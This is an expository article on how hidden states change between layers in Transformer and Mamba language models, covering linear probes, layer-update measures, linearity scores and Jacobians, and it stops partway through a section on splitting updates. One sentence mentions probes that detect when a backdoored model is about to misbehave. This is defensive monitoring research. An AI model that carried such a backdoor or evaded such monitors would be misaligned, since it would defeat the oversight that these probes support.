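# Studying how representations change between layers, rather than what they store, in Transformer and state-space language models

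## What a layer stores and what a layer changes

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer replaces every vector with a new one of the same length. A token's vector after layer l is its hidden state at that layer, written h_l, and h_0 is the vector that enters the first layer. The model uses the hidden state after the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token.

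Many researchers study what hidden states contain. They collect a layer's hidden states over many texts and test whether a property, such as each word's part of speech, can be recovered from them. One can also study how far a layer moves the hidden state, in which direction, and whether the move affects the model's output. Yoo (2026) draws this distinction in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* and studies the changes by splitting each one into a part that can be predicted from the token's own hidden state and a remainder. Findings about what hidden states contain do not establish how layers change them, or the reverse, partly because of how the layers are built and partly because of what the usual methods measure.

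### The residual stream and the layer update

Most current language models are Transformers, and a Transformer layer has two parts. The first is attention. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from their hidden states. This is the only step at which information moves between tokens. The second part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

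Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. A skip connection copies the input across, and the layer adds its own contribution to the copy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write this out as two additions. With the layers numbered so that h_l is the input, they are:

h′ = h_l + Attn(h_l)

h_(l+1) = h′ + MLP(h′)

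Together, the two lines have the form h_(l+1) = h_l + F(h_l), where F is everything the layer contributes. (For a Transformer, F also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, which this shorthand omits.) The difference h_(l+1) − h_l is the layer update. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that h_l equals h_0 plus the updates of all the layers up to that point. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it central to the study of Transformers. It is useful because it separates a deep computation into additive terms, each with a known origin. The terms depend on one another, since each layer computes its update from the sum of the earlier terms.

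The equations omit normalisation. Most current models rescale the vector to a standard length before attention and before the MLP, an arrangement known as pre-norm. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, normalisation is approximately a linear map with a single scaling factor, and that the neighbouring matrices can absorb most of it. This is reasonable when tracing where a contribution came from, but less so when measuring lengths, as discussed below.

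State-space models replace attention with a different way of moving information between tokens. The best known is Mamba. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) write a Mamba layer as h_(l+1) = h_l + Mamba(h_l), the same form as a Transformer layer. Inside the Mamba block, a matrix first projects the input, a short convolution blends each token with its close neighbours, a state-space component carries information over longer distances, and another matrix projects the result back to the width of the residual stream.

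The state-space component has a state of its own, and here the vocabulary invites confusion. In outline, if u_t is the component's input at token t, it computes

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t u_t, and the output y_t = C_t s_t,

so that s_t is a summary, of fixed size, of the text so far. In Mamba the coefficients depend on the current input, which lets the component retain some tokens and let others fade. Many authors call s_t a hidden state as well. It helps to picture a grid with the tokens of the text running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. The recurrent state s_t travels along a row, from one token to the next within a single layer. The hidden state h_l climbs a column, from one layer to the next at a single token. A comparison of s_t with s_(t−1) concerns how the model's memory of the text changes as it reads on; the layer update concerns what one more layer of processing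 does to one token.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz analyze only the residual stream. This lets them directly compare Transformers, Mamba models and Jamba2, a hybrid that alternates the two kinds of layer. However, their analysis doesn't cover what a Mamba layer retains in s_t without passing it to the output.

### Reading a property with a linear probe

The linear probe is the standard tool for testing what a hidden state contains. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and the method has hardly changed since. The analyst runs the trained model on labelled examples and records the hidden state h_l at layer l for each one. The analyst then trains a classifier, softmax(W h_l + b), to predict the labels from these vectors, where W is a matrix, b is a vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.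 Training changes only W and b, and the model's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the analyst tests the probe on examples not used in training, and repeats the procedure with a new W and b at each remaining layer.

Training a linear probe for a yes-or-no property fits a flat boundary between the hidden states of positive and negative examples. The probe's accuracy measures how well such a boundary separates them. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

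Interpreting a probe's score requires a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label or from probing the same network with random weights. Probes of random networks score surprisingly well. He also stresses that the score depends on the probe, the labelled data, the model and the model's training data, although researchers usually report it as a fact about the model.

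A probe may, for instance, learn the task by itself. Hidden states carry the identity of the word they represent, so a flexible enough classifier can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the dominance of Transformers, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. They also built a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random tags, so the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks selectivity.

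Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Their probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. When they cut its hidden layer to 10 units, real-task accuracy was still 97.2%, while control accuracy fell to 80.6%.

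Which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech depends on whether one measures accuracy or selectivity. Probes on the first layer were more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe on any task that involves words.

Control tasks rely on the assumption that hidden states cannot contain randomly assigned labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence pointed to the opposite. A random label attached to a word is still a function of the word, which hidden states do encode. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties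 of single words and is hard to extend to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it for probes that predict whether patching a given hidden state into a model will succeed. Because success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, one of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes beat that control in all 50 cases, by a mean AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

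Even when a probe has passed its controls, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with the example of block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Ravichander and colleagues found experimental evidence for this concern, as Belinkov reports. They trained models on data in which a certain property never varied and so could not help with the task, yet probes still recovered the property.

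To find out whether a model uses a property, one has to interfere with it. Amnesic probing, a method due to Elazar and colleagues, takes the direction w along which a linear probe reads the property and deletes it from the hidden state:

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The model then continues its computation from h̃, and the analyst measures how much its predictions worsen. Elazar and colleagues found that a high probe score does not necessarily go with a large drop in performance. In an earlier study, however, Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement by adjusting hidden states along a probe's gradient, which suggests that the model did rely on what the probe had found. Whether a model uses the information a probe finds therefore varies by case, and a null result is weak evidence that it doesn't, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold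 a second copy elsewhere. For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, detecting the information is enough, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that recognised when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%.

Probing also requires the analyst to name a property in advance, and no control or intervention removes this limit. Belinkov notes that this ties the research to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to properties that somebody already thought relevant. When he wrote, there had been only isolated attempts to let categories emerge from the hidden states. A layer might mainly compute something that no one has labeled, and a full set of probes would not detect it. The layer update can be computed without labels, by subtracting the representation before the layer from the one after it, although some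 researchers then use labels to train classifiers on the updates.

### Why a probe can improve with depth

Alain and Bengio noticed that probes tend to get better from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, an image network whose blocks also add their output to their input, a probe trained to name the object in a picture was wrong 94% of the time after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth, with one slight reversal on the way. Strictly speaking, the later blocks cannot be adding information about what the picture shows, although the falling error rate may suggest that they are.

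Write H_l for the hidden states of all tokens after layer l, taken together, and Z for any property of the input. Mutual information, I(Z; H_l), measures how much knowledge of H_l reduces uncertainty about Z. Since the layer computes H_(l+1) from H_l and from nothing else, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Z; H_(l+1)) ≤ I(Z; H_l)

A layer can preserve, lose, or rearrange information about the input, but it cannot add any. Rearranging the information can sometimes make a property's values separable by a flat boundary. Rising probe accuracy on H_l therefore means that the property has become easier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout has at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn someone about the lion in time.

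In the same paper, probe error on a small network for recognising handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before training, when all the weights were still random. The error fell because the network's first nonlinear step spreads the images out in a way that suits a linear classifier, not because the network had learned anything about digits.

Mutual information is a better measure than probe loss for questions about what a layer stores, as Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They point out that probe losses can violate the data-processing inequality, while mutual information stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. No one can reliably estimate mutual information for vectors with thousands of entries, so they train a second network to compress groups of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes,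 then count how often codes occur together. The compression loses information, so they only compare the estimates within one experiment and don't interpret their absolute values.

For language models, this argument needs a qualification, because a probe usually reads the hidden state of one token, and that token can gain information from others through attention or a state-space component. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, study a task where one can follow this exactly. Each input token stands for a reshuffling of a few objects, and the model must give the objects' order after all the shuffles so far. At the bottom of the network, each token's vector reflects only its own shuffle. In one of the two procedures they find that trained Transformers learn, every layer merges adjacent stretches, so that after layer l a token's hidden state holds the combined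 effect of the last 2^l shuffles. The order after eight shuffles is then available at the eighth token after three layers. A probe for it at that token fails before that point and succeeds after it, because the token has gained information that was previously spread across all eight tokens.

The same study reports a case in which information is hard to access. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many two-object swaps produce it, so the final order determines this parity. Yet Li and colleagues show a trained model in which a linear probe cannot read the parity.

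Probe accuracy at one token can thus rise across layers because information moved in from other tokens or because information already at that token was rearranged, and the two can't be distinguished from the accuracy curve alone. In a Transformer, the MLP processes each token separately, so the inequality holds token by token across the MLP, and any improvement between h′ and h_(l+1) must come from easier access to information already there. Across attention, the improvement could come from either source or both.

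### Measuring how far a layer moves a token

Two quantities describe a layer's update without reference to any property. The relative size, |h_(l+1) − h_l| / |h_l|, is the length of the update divided by the length of the state it changes. The cosine between successive hidden states is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The two are not interchangeable, because an update that doubles every entry of the state has a relative size of 1 but leaves the direction unchanged, so the cosine is also 1.

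What connects them is the direction of the update relative to the state. If r is the relative size and c the cosine between the update and h_l, then

cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²).

Several papers report c itself. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses c and the relative size to describe what each layer adds. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) suggests that a layer writes a new feature into the stream when c is near zero, erases an existing feature when c is negative, and strengthens one when c is positive. This interpretation assumes that different features occupy perpendicular directions, and is best treated as a rule of thumb.

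Cosines between successive hidden states are usually close to 1, but a high cosine does not by itself show that a layer contributes little. *Deja Vu* (2023) examined the OPT family of Transformers and found values near 1 across both skip connections of a layer, except in the first layer. It attributed this to the residual stream being much longer than what each part adds to it. *ShortGPT* (2024) traces the stream's length to the pre-norm design. At initialisation, the length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, because each layer adds a vector and nothing shortens the sum. For example, suppose the stream is the sum of n perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the next layer adds another perpendicular vector of the same length. The length of the added vector relative to the stream is then 1/√n, and the cosine between the stream before and after the layer is √(n/(n+1)).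 As n rises from 1 to 30, the relative length falls from 1 to 0.18 and the cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.98, even though every layer adds a vector of the same length.

A longer vector is not necessarily more influential. Attention and the MLP receive a rescaled copy of the stream, so doubling h_l leaves the next layer's input, and therefore its update, practically unchanged. The doubling is a change of relative size 1, but it has little effect on the next layer except to halve the size of that layer's update relative to the stream.

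Hidden states also tend to share a large common component, which raises the cosine between any two of them. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracts each layer's average vector before comparing, so its cosines are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for adjacent layers of Llama whose contributions point in opposing directions. To estimate which cosines arise by chance, it compares contributions from different tokens. These cosines have a mean of about −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The standard deviation would be 1/√4096, or 0.016, if the contributions were spread evenly over the stream's 4,096 dimensions. It is larger because they cluster in some 500 to 800 dimensions. The paper's threshold of −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean.

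### Two layers that separate the measurements

Suppose a model's hidden states have two coordinates, (x, y), and are spread evenly in all directions around the origin. A linear probe can recover the sign of x perfectly. If a layer then rotates the plane by 90 degrees, (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The update is (−y − x, x − y), which is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as the state, and the cosine between the old and new states is 0, so both measures show a large change. A new probe trained on the output still scores 100%, because x is now the second coordinate. The mutual information between the state and the sign of x is also unchanged, because a rotation is invertible. But the old probe, applied to the new states without retraining, reads −y and does no better than chance. This is why some researchers apply a probe trained at one layer to other layers instead of fitting a new one at each.

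The opposite case arises with four equally frequent hidden states, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), when the property is the sign of the product xy. The positive examples sit at two opposite corners of a square and the negative ones at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly, or 75%, by cutting off one corner.

Suppose the layer now writes 0.1·xy into a third coordinate that was previously empty. An MLP can do this with two hidden units, because xy equals |x + y| − 1 on these four points. The update has length 0.1, which is 7% of the state's length of √2, and the cosine between the states before and after the update is 0.998. Someone looking for layers to remove might well start with this one. However, the third coordinate raises a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 100%. The layer adds no information, since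 x and y already determine their product, but it makes the product linearly readable.

The probe would still score perfectly if the third coordinate were 0.001·xy instead of 0.1·xy, but it would need larger weights, and the update would be almost invisible. In practice, noise limits how small the coordinate can be. If the 0.1·xy coordinate also carried random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.1, a probe that read only that coordinate would be right about 84% of the time. Whether the model itself benefits depends on whether some later layer gives the third coordinate enough weight.

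The relative size of a layer's change and its effect on a retrained probe's score cannot be inferred from each other. A change of 141% can leave the score unchanged, while one of 7% can raise it from 75% to 100%.

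## Fitting one linear map from each layer to the next

One can describe what a layer does by fitting a single matrix that maps its input hidden states to its output hidden states, for every token of every text. If the matrix predicts the outputs well, it could perhaps replace the layer's attention and MLP with one multiplication. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted such matrices to models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families and reported a near-perfect fit between adjacent layers. But much of that fit comes from the skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

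### The linearity score

The method starts from the hidden states of n tokens before and after a layer. Stacked as rows, they form two matrices, X and Y, with one column for each of the d entries of a hidden state. The analyst first centres both matrices by subtracting each column's average, so that a component shared by all tokens doesn't count. Next, the analyst divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This gives X̃ and Ỹ, which both have a total squared length of 1. Finally, the analyst finds the d × d matrix A that brings X̃A as close as possible to Ỹ and subtracts the remaining squared error from 1:

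linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

If A contained only zeros, the error would be 1, so the score can't fall below 0. A score of 1 means that A predicts every output perfectly. The score is the R² of a linear regression, the share of the outputs' variance that the inputs explain. Razzhigaev and colleagues derived it from Procrustes similarity, an older measure that restricts A to rotations and reflections. They normalise because hidden states differ greatly in length from layer to layer.

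The idea has a precedent in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), which defined a linearity score for the components of BERT, a Transformer that fills in hidden words. The score is the average cosine between a component's actual output and a linear prediction of it, so it ignores errors in the predicted vector's length.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers scored close to 1 in every model they tested, and they report 0.99 as typical. They then subtracted each layer's input from its output, so that the matrix had to predict only the update the layer adds to the residual stream. The scores fell markedly, although the paper shows by how much only in a plot. They attribute the difference to the small size of these updates.

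### What the skip connection contributes

For example, suppose that a layer's updates are perpendicular to the hidden states and 10% as long, after centring. If A copies the input, the error is the update, whose squared length is 1% of the state's. The output's squared length is 1.01 times the state's, so copying leaves 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%, unexplained. The linearity score is therefore at least 0.990, even if the regression captures nothing about the layer's own computation.

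The two scores also have an exact relationship. Any matrix that predicts the output is the sum of the copying matrix and a matrix that predicts the update, so the best predictions of the output and of the update leave the same error. The scores differ only in what they divide this error by. If U stands for the centred updates and Y for the centred outputs, then

1 − (score on states) = (1 − score on updates) × ‖U‖² / ‖Y‖²

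In the example, the last factor is 0.0099, so update scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give state scores of 0.990, 0.995 and 1. A state score of 0.99 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the updates are. If the updates are perpendicular to the states, a score of 0.99 means that the matrix explains almost none of the updates' variance when they are 10% as long as the states, but 88% of it when they are 30% as long.

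The second layer in the previous section's worked example illustrates the problem. It wrote 0.1·xy into an empty third coordinate. Over the example's four hidden states, xy is uncorrelated with both x and y, so the best linear prediction of the update is zero and the update score is 0. Yet the state score is 1 − 0.01/2.01, or 0.995. A linear probe could read xy perfectly only after this layer, and no linear layer could have made that change.

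Measurements on real models suggest that the example is not extreme. In OPT-175B, the largest model that *Deja Vu* examined, the cosine between successive hidden states was about 0.99 from the second layer on. After the first layer, the outputs of attention and the MLP were short, as described earlier, and nearly perpendicular to their inputs. If the whole layer's update is also perpendicular to its input, a cosine of 0.99 means that the update is 14% as long as the input, and a rescaled copy of the input accounts for all but 2% of the output's squared length. These figures are only a rough guide to the linearity score, because centring removes the component that all tokens share and could make the updates longer relative to the states.

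Later layers can depend on an earlier layer's update even when it is small. *Deja Vu* ran parts of OPT-175B in parallel, so that later parts received inputs missing small updates from the parts just before them. When each layer's MLP received the same input as its attention, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell only from 78% to 77%. When the layers ran in pairs, with both layers in each pair receiving the same input, accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options.

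The skip connection also keeps the layers in roughly the same coordinates. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared two measures of similarity between layers in a small image-recognition Transformer. One was the cosine between a single image's representations at different layers. The other, centred kernel alignment, compares the relations between many images and is unaffected by rotation. The two followed similar curves across depth. If the layers had rotated their inputs substantially, the cosine would have fallen while centred kernel alignment stayed high, so Jiang and colleagues infer that the layers rotate them little and attribute this to the skip connections.

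### Training, pruning and a regulariser

Razzhigaev and colleagues also tracked linearity during training. In open models with saved intermediate versions, the average score on hidden states gradually fell over pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. For fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task, they measured the score on updates instead. They fine-tuned seven models on three language-understanding tasks and on reward modelling, in which a model learns to rate answers as people would. The update score rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by between 0.004 and 0.382. Some of the increases are uncertain, such as 0.081 ± 0.070 for Llama 2 7B on one task.

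The first of these trends concerns states and the second concerns updates, though Razzhigaev and colleagues present them as opposites. The state score can fall during pretraining without any layer's update becoming less linear. For example, if the update score stays at 0.5 while updates perpendicular to the states grow from 10% to 20% of the states' length, the state score falls from 0.995 to 0.981.

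In another experiment, they removed the most linear layers one by one and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Removing a few layers raised perplexity only slightly. It rose less when they replaced each removed layer with a fitted linear map and then trained the maps to reproduce the original layers' outputs. This makes sense because removing a layer is the same as replacing it with the copying matrix, and a fitted matrix can do better. However, ranking layers by state score partly selects those with short updates, so the small effect of removing them is weak evidence that their updates are linear.

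The most surprising result came from a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with the Mistral architecture from scratch and penalised the angle between adjacent hidden states:

L = λ Σ (1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1)))

The linearity scores fell at every layer, although the penalty pulls each output towards a copy of the input and so might be expected to make the layers more linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues specify in their conclusion that the fall concerns the layers without their skip connections. They suggest that the model compensates for smaller changes with more nonlinear processing, but call this a hypothesis that needs further work. In any case, outputs can be closer to their inputs while linearity falls, because the penalty restricts the angle through which an update can turn the state, while the update score measures how predictable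 the update is.

The regularised models also scored higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the 650-million-parameter model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the 150-million-parameter one. GPT-4 gave their stories higher marks, and linear probes of the larger model's hidden states were more accurate. But the paper reports only one result per model, with no measure of variation between training runs. A third of the larger model's gain on SuperGLUE comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its score rose from 48.5% to 57.5%. Penalising the squared distance between adjacent states instead of the angle raised the smaller model's average slightly at one penalty strength and lowered it at another.

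All these scores are averages over tokens, which can hide rare exceptions. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of tokens for which the linear prediction was poor. They propose that a few strongly nonlinear tokens may greatly affect the model's behaviour, though they did not test this by intervening on those tokens.

### Later fits of the layers' own contributions

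Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, later fitted a linear map from each layer's input directly to its update in GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, and Mistral 7B, which has 32. In GPT-2, R² was about 0.95 at every depth. In Mistral, it was 0.17 for the first layer, 0.58 for the sixteenth and 0.93 for the last. Salfati interprets this increase to mean that early layers build features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly.

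These values are probably too high. Salfati appears to have computed R² on the same 8,192 tokens he used to fit the maps. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and an ordinary regression with 4,096 inputs and 8,192 examples would explain about half the variance of pure noise. He used ridge regression, which reduces this effect by penalising large weights, but he doesn't report the penalty's strength. His formula also omits centring, so a constant that a layer adds to every token can count towards R².

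Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoided the first problem by testing each map on held-out tokens. He studied only the MLPs, without attention or the skip connection, in three models with 12 layers each. Across the 36 MLPs, R² ranged from 0.22 in GPT-2's ninth layer to 0.996 in its third, and it didn't change steadily with depth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, yet R² was 0.45 for its second MLP and 0.95 for GPT-2's. Whipp concludes that an MLP's linearity depends on what it has learned and isn't determined by its architecture. The pattern across layers hardly changed when he replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

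Whipp also tested what the linear maps miss by adding a term that multiplies pairs of linear combinations of the inputs. This could capture an operation such as xy, but the median gain in R² was below 0.01. The term allowed only 16 such products, so one with more products or a different form might have captured more.

His work also shows that fitting a linear map by gradient descent can make a nearly linear MLP look strongly nonlinear. When he trained a map this way for GPT-2's second MLP, it reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact least-squares solution scores 0.95. Training was very slow because a few entries of GPT-2's vectors vary far more than the rest.

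The same uneven variance can also make an MLP look more linear than it is. Overall R² weights each output entry by its variance, so a single highly variable direction can determine the result. GPT-2's third MLP had an overall R² of 0.996, but the median R² of its individual entries was only 0.16. Pythia's first MLP is close to linear for most entries, with an overall R² of 0.92 and a median of 0.89. Salfati's 0.95 for GPT-2's whole layers does not necessarily conflict with Whipp's much lower values for several of the model's MLPs, because Salfati's updates include attention and a few directions may dominate his measure.

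Low-variance directions can matter for the output. Salfati found that two of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance of GPT-2's hidden states after one of its early layers. He then restricted the hidden states in the middle layers to their most variable directions. Keeping 99% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 524, and even keeping 99.9% raised it to 145. A linear map that explains 99% of the next layer's variance could therefore miss most of what later layers use.

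Replacement experiments show that a high R² doesn't guarantee a small rise in perplexity. In llama-160m, Whipp replaced the first MLP with its best linear map, which had an R² of 0.96, and perplexity rose by 76 from about 41. Replacing the second MLP in GPT-2, where the R² was 0.95, raised perplexity by only about one point. Salfati replaced the whole last layer of Mistral with a linear map, which raised perplexity by 1.71 points. Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151, and the fit at successive layers dropped from 0.94 to 0.60. Each replacement slightly changes the inputs to later layers, so errors accumulate, and a linear map that works on the model's normal hidden states can fail on the altered ones.

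Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, report nearly perfect linearity for both the states and the updates of two models that process images and text. Both results are weak evidence of linearity. They used 1,563 text tokens with 4,096 entries each, and a matrix can generally fit any set of outputs exactly when there are fewer tokens than entries. Their formula for the update score subtracts the normalised input from the normalised output but doesn't rescale the difference to length 1. The best predictions of the output and of the update leave the same error, so without that rescaling the formula always returns the state score. They used more image tokens (21,964), but these came from only 16 questions.

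All these results concern Transformers. The relationship between the two scores also holds for Mamba layers, which have the same kind of skip connection, so a high state score for Mamba would be just as uninformative without the length of its updates. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) includes Mamba, but it measures whether inputs that are close neighbours at one layer are still neighbours at the next. This consistency fell by 0.31 to 0.59 on entry to the last layer in the Transformers Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo, but by only 0.09 to 0.11 in Mamba. Qwen, also a Transformer, changed even less than Mamba, so architecture alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't measure linearity, because a linear map can change which inputs are neighbours by stretching some directions more than others.

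### Linear shortcuts to the last layer

Researchers have also fitted linear maps that skip many layers, usually to see what a model would predict if it stopped early. The simplest way to see this, the logit lens, needs no fitting. It applies the model's final output step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer. This relies on the middle and last layers using the same coordinates.

The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) relaxes this assumption. For each middle layer, it learns a matrix and a constant vector that convert the hidden state into a substitute for the final one. Training minimises the difference, measured by KL divergence, between the probability distribution predicted from the substitute and the one the model actually outputs. Directions that barely affect the output therefore have little influence on the map, even if hidden states vary widely along them.

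Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (*Jump to Conclusions*, 2023) instead used ordinary linear regression to fit a map between every pair of layers. They compared each map with copying the hidden state unchanged, which shows how much of the fit goes beyond what the skip connection provides. They tested on held-out sentences and averaged R² equally over the entries of the hidden state, which limits the influence of a few highly variable entries.

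The fitted maps beat copying throughout both GPT-2 and BERT. In BERT, copying failed almost completely between most layers, even though BERT also has skip connections. One likely reason is that BERT normalises the sum after each addition, so a layer's input doesn't reach its output unchanged. For the 48-layer version of GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues also converted the substitutes for the final state into predictions. Up to layer 44, the fitted map's top token matched the model's more often than the logit lens's did, by over 20 percentage points. Even in early layers, it matched 28% to 45% of the time. Maps fitted to Wikipedia sentences also worked on news articles, and vice versa, with a modest loss of accuracy.

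In a further experiment on a 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues replaced one type of component at a time with linear maps in all the layers after a chosen point. Replacing attention did less harm than replacing the MLPs or normalisation. This is striking because the substitute for attention uses only the token's own vector, so no information can move between tokens after that point. They suggest that the model often finishes gathering context in its early layers. However, they tested only single sentences, and late attention layers might matter more in longer texts.

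The fit of a shortcut map measures how well an early hidden state predicts a later one, but it does not show what the layers in between do. Suppose one layer rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees and the next rotates it back. The best map across both layers simply copies its input and fits perfectly, even though each layer made a large change.

### The derivative of a layer at one input

A regression finds one matrix for all hidden states. The Jacobian instead describes how a layer responds at a single one. It is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of the output with respect to every entry of the input, and it predicts the effect of a small change δ to the hidden state:

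h_(l+1)(h_l + δ) ≈ h_(l+1)(h_l) + J δ

The skip connection gives h_(l+1) = h_l + F(h_l), so the Jacobian is J = I + J_F, where the identity matrix I represents copying and J_F is the derivative of the layer's own contribution. Whole Jacobians from different layers would be similar partly because they all contain I, just as hidden states are similar partly because each layer copies its input forward.

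The layer that writes 0.1·xy shows how much a Jacobian and a regression can differ. Suppose it computes this product for all values of x and y. The derivative of the third coordinate is then 0.1y with respect to x and 0.1x with respect to y, so a small increase in either x or y raises the third coordinate at (1, 1) and lowers it at (−1, −1). Averaged over the four states, both derivatives are zero, as are the regression coefficients for x and y. The regression coefficients therefore don't reveal that the third coordinate depends on x and y, although the Jacobian does at each of the four states.

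The Jacobian is exact only for very small changes around one input, and a different text gives a different matrix. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the Jacobian has about 17 million, and a Transformer layer has another Jacobian for each earlier token that attention can read. Multiplying the Jacobian by a few chosen directions takes less computation than finding the whole matrix. Fitting separate maps to groups of similar hidden states is a compromise between a single fitted map and the Jacobian, since the maps can differ between groups but each still summarises many tokens.

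## Splitting an update into a per-token part and a remainder

Yoo fits a separate map to each group of similar hidden states. Each map predicts a token's next hidden state from its current one alone, and the remainder is the part it fails to predict. Yoo concludes that most of a layer's update follows a simple per-token pattern, while the computation that matters for the output is mainly in the remainder. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the fitting procedure produces some of the geometric pattern by itself, and because a larger error usually changes the output more, regardless of its direction.

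### The procedure

Yoo studied seven small open models: DistilGPT2, four Pythia Transformers with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models with 130 million and 370 million. Yoo used 2,000 texts for training and 500 for testing, all from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Yoo cut or padded each text to 192 tokens and picked eight tokens from it at random. This gave about 17,000 pairs of successive hidden states, h_l and h_(l+1), at each layer.

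For each hidden state, Yoo finds its 64 nearest neighbours, the hidden states at the same layer that have the highest cosine with it. Yoo then chooses the map T that minimises the squared error summed over these neighbours:

Σ |h_(l+1) − T(h_l)|²

T always treats each token separately, and Yoo also restricts its form. A diagonal map multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own non-negative number, so it can't mix entries or reverse their signs. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the hidden state without changing its length. If a layer makes a hidden state 20% longer, an orthogonal map's output must be off by at least 17% of the new length. A low-rank map is a matrix whose outputs are all combinations of a few directions, and Yoo tried limits from 4 to 64 directions. Yoo also compared linear maps with small MLPs, which can be nonlinear.

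The split is uninformative unless the map is restricted in some way. *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* shows that every operation in a Transformer, including attention, can be written as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. Its linear system for a given text reproduces the model's predicted output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. A matrix that can change freely with the input can therefore reproduce anything a layer does. Yoo's method requires one map to serve a whole neighbourhood, so the map could fail to fit.

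Once T is fixed, three vectors describe what happened to a token:

full update: Δ_full = h_(l+1) − h_l

fitted update: Δ_tok = T(h_l) − h_l

remainder: r = h_(l+1) − T(h_l)

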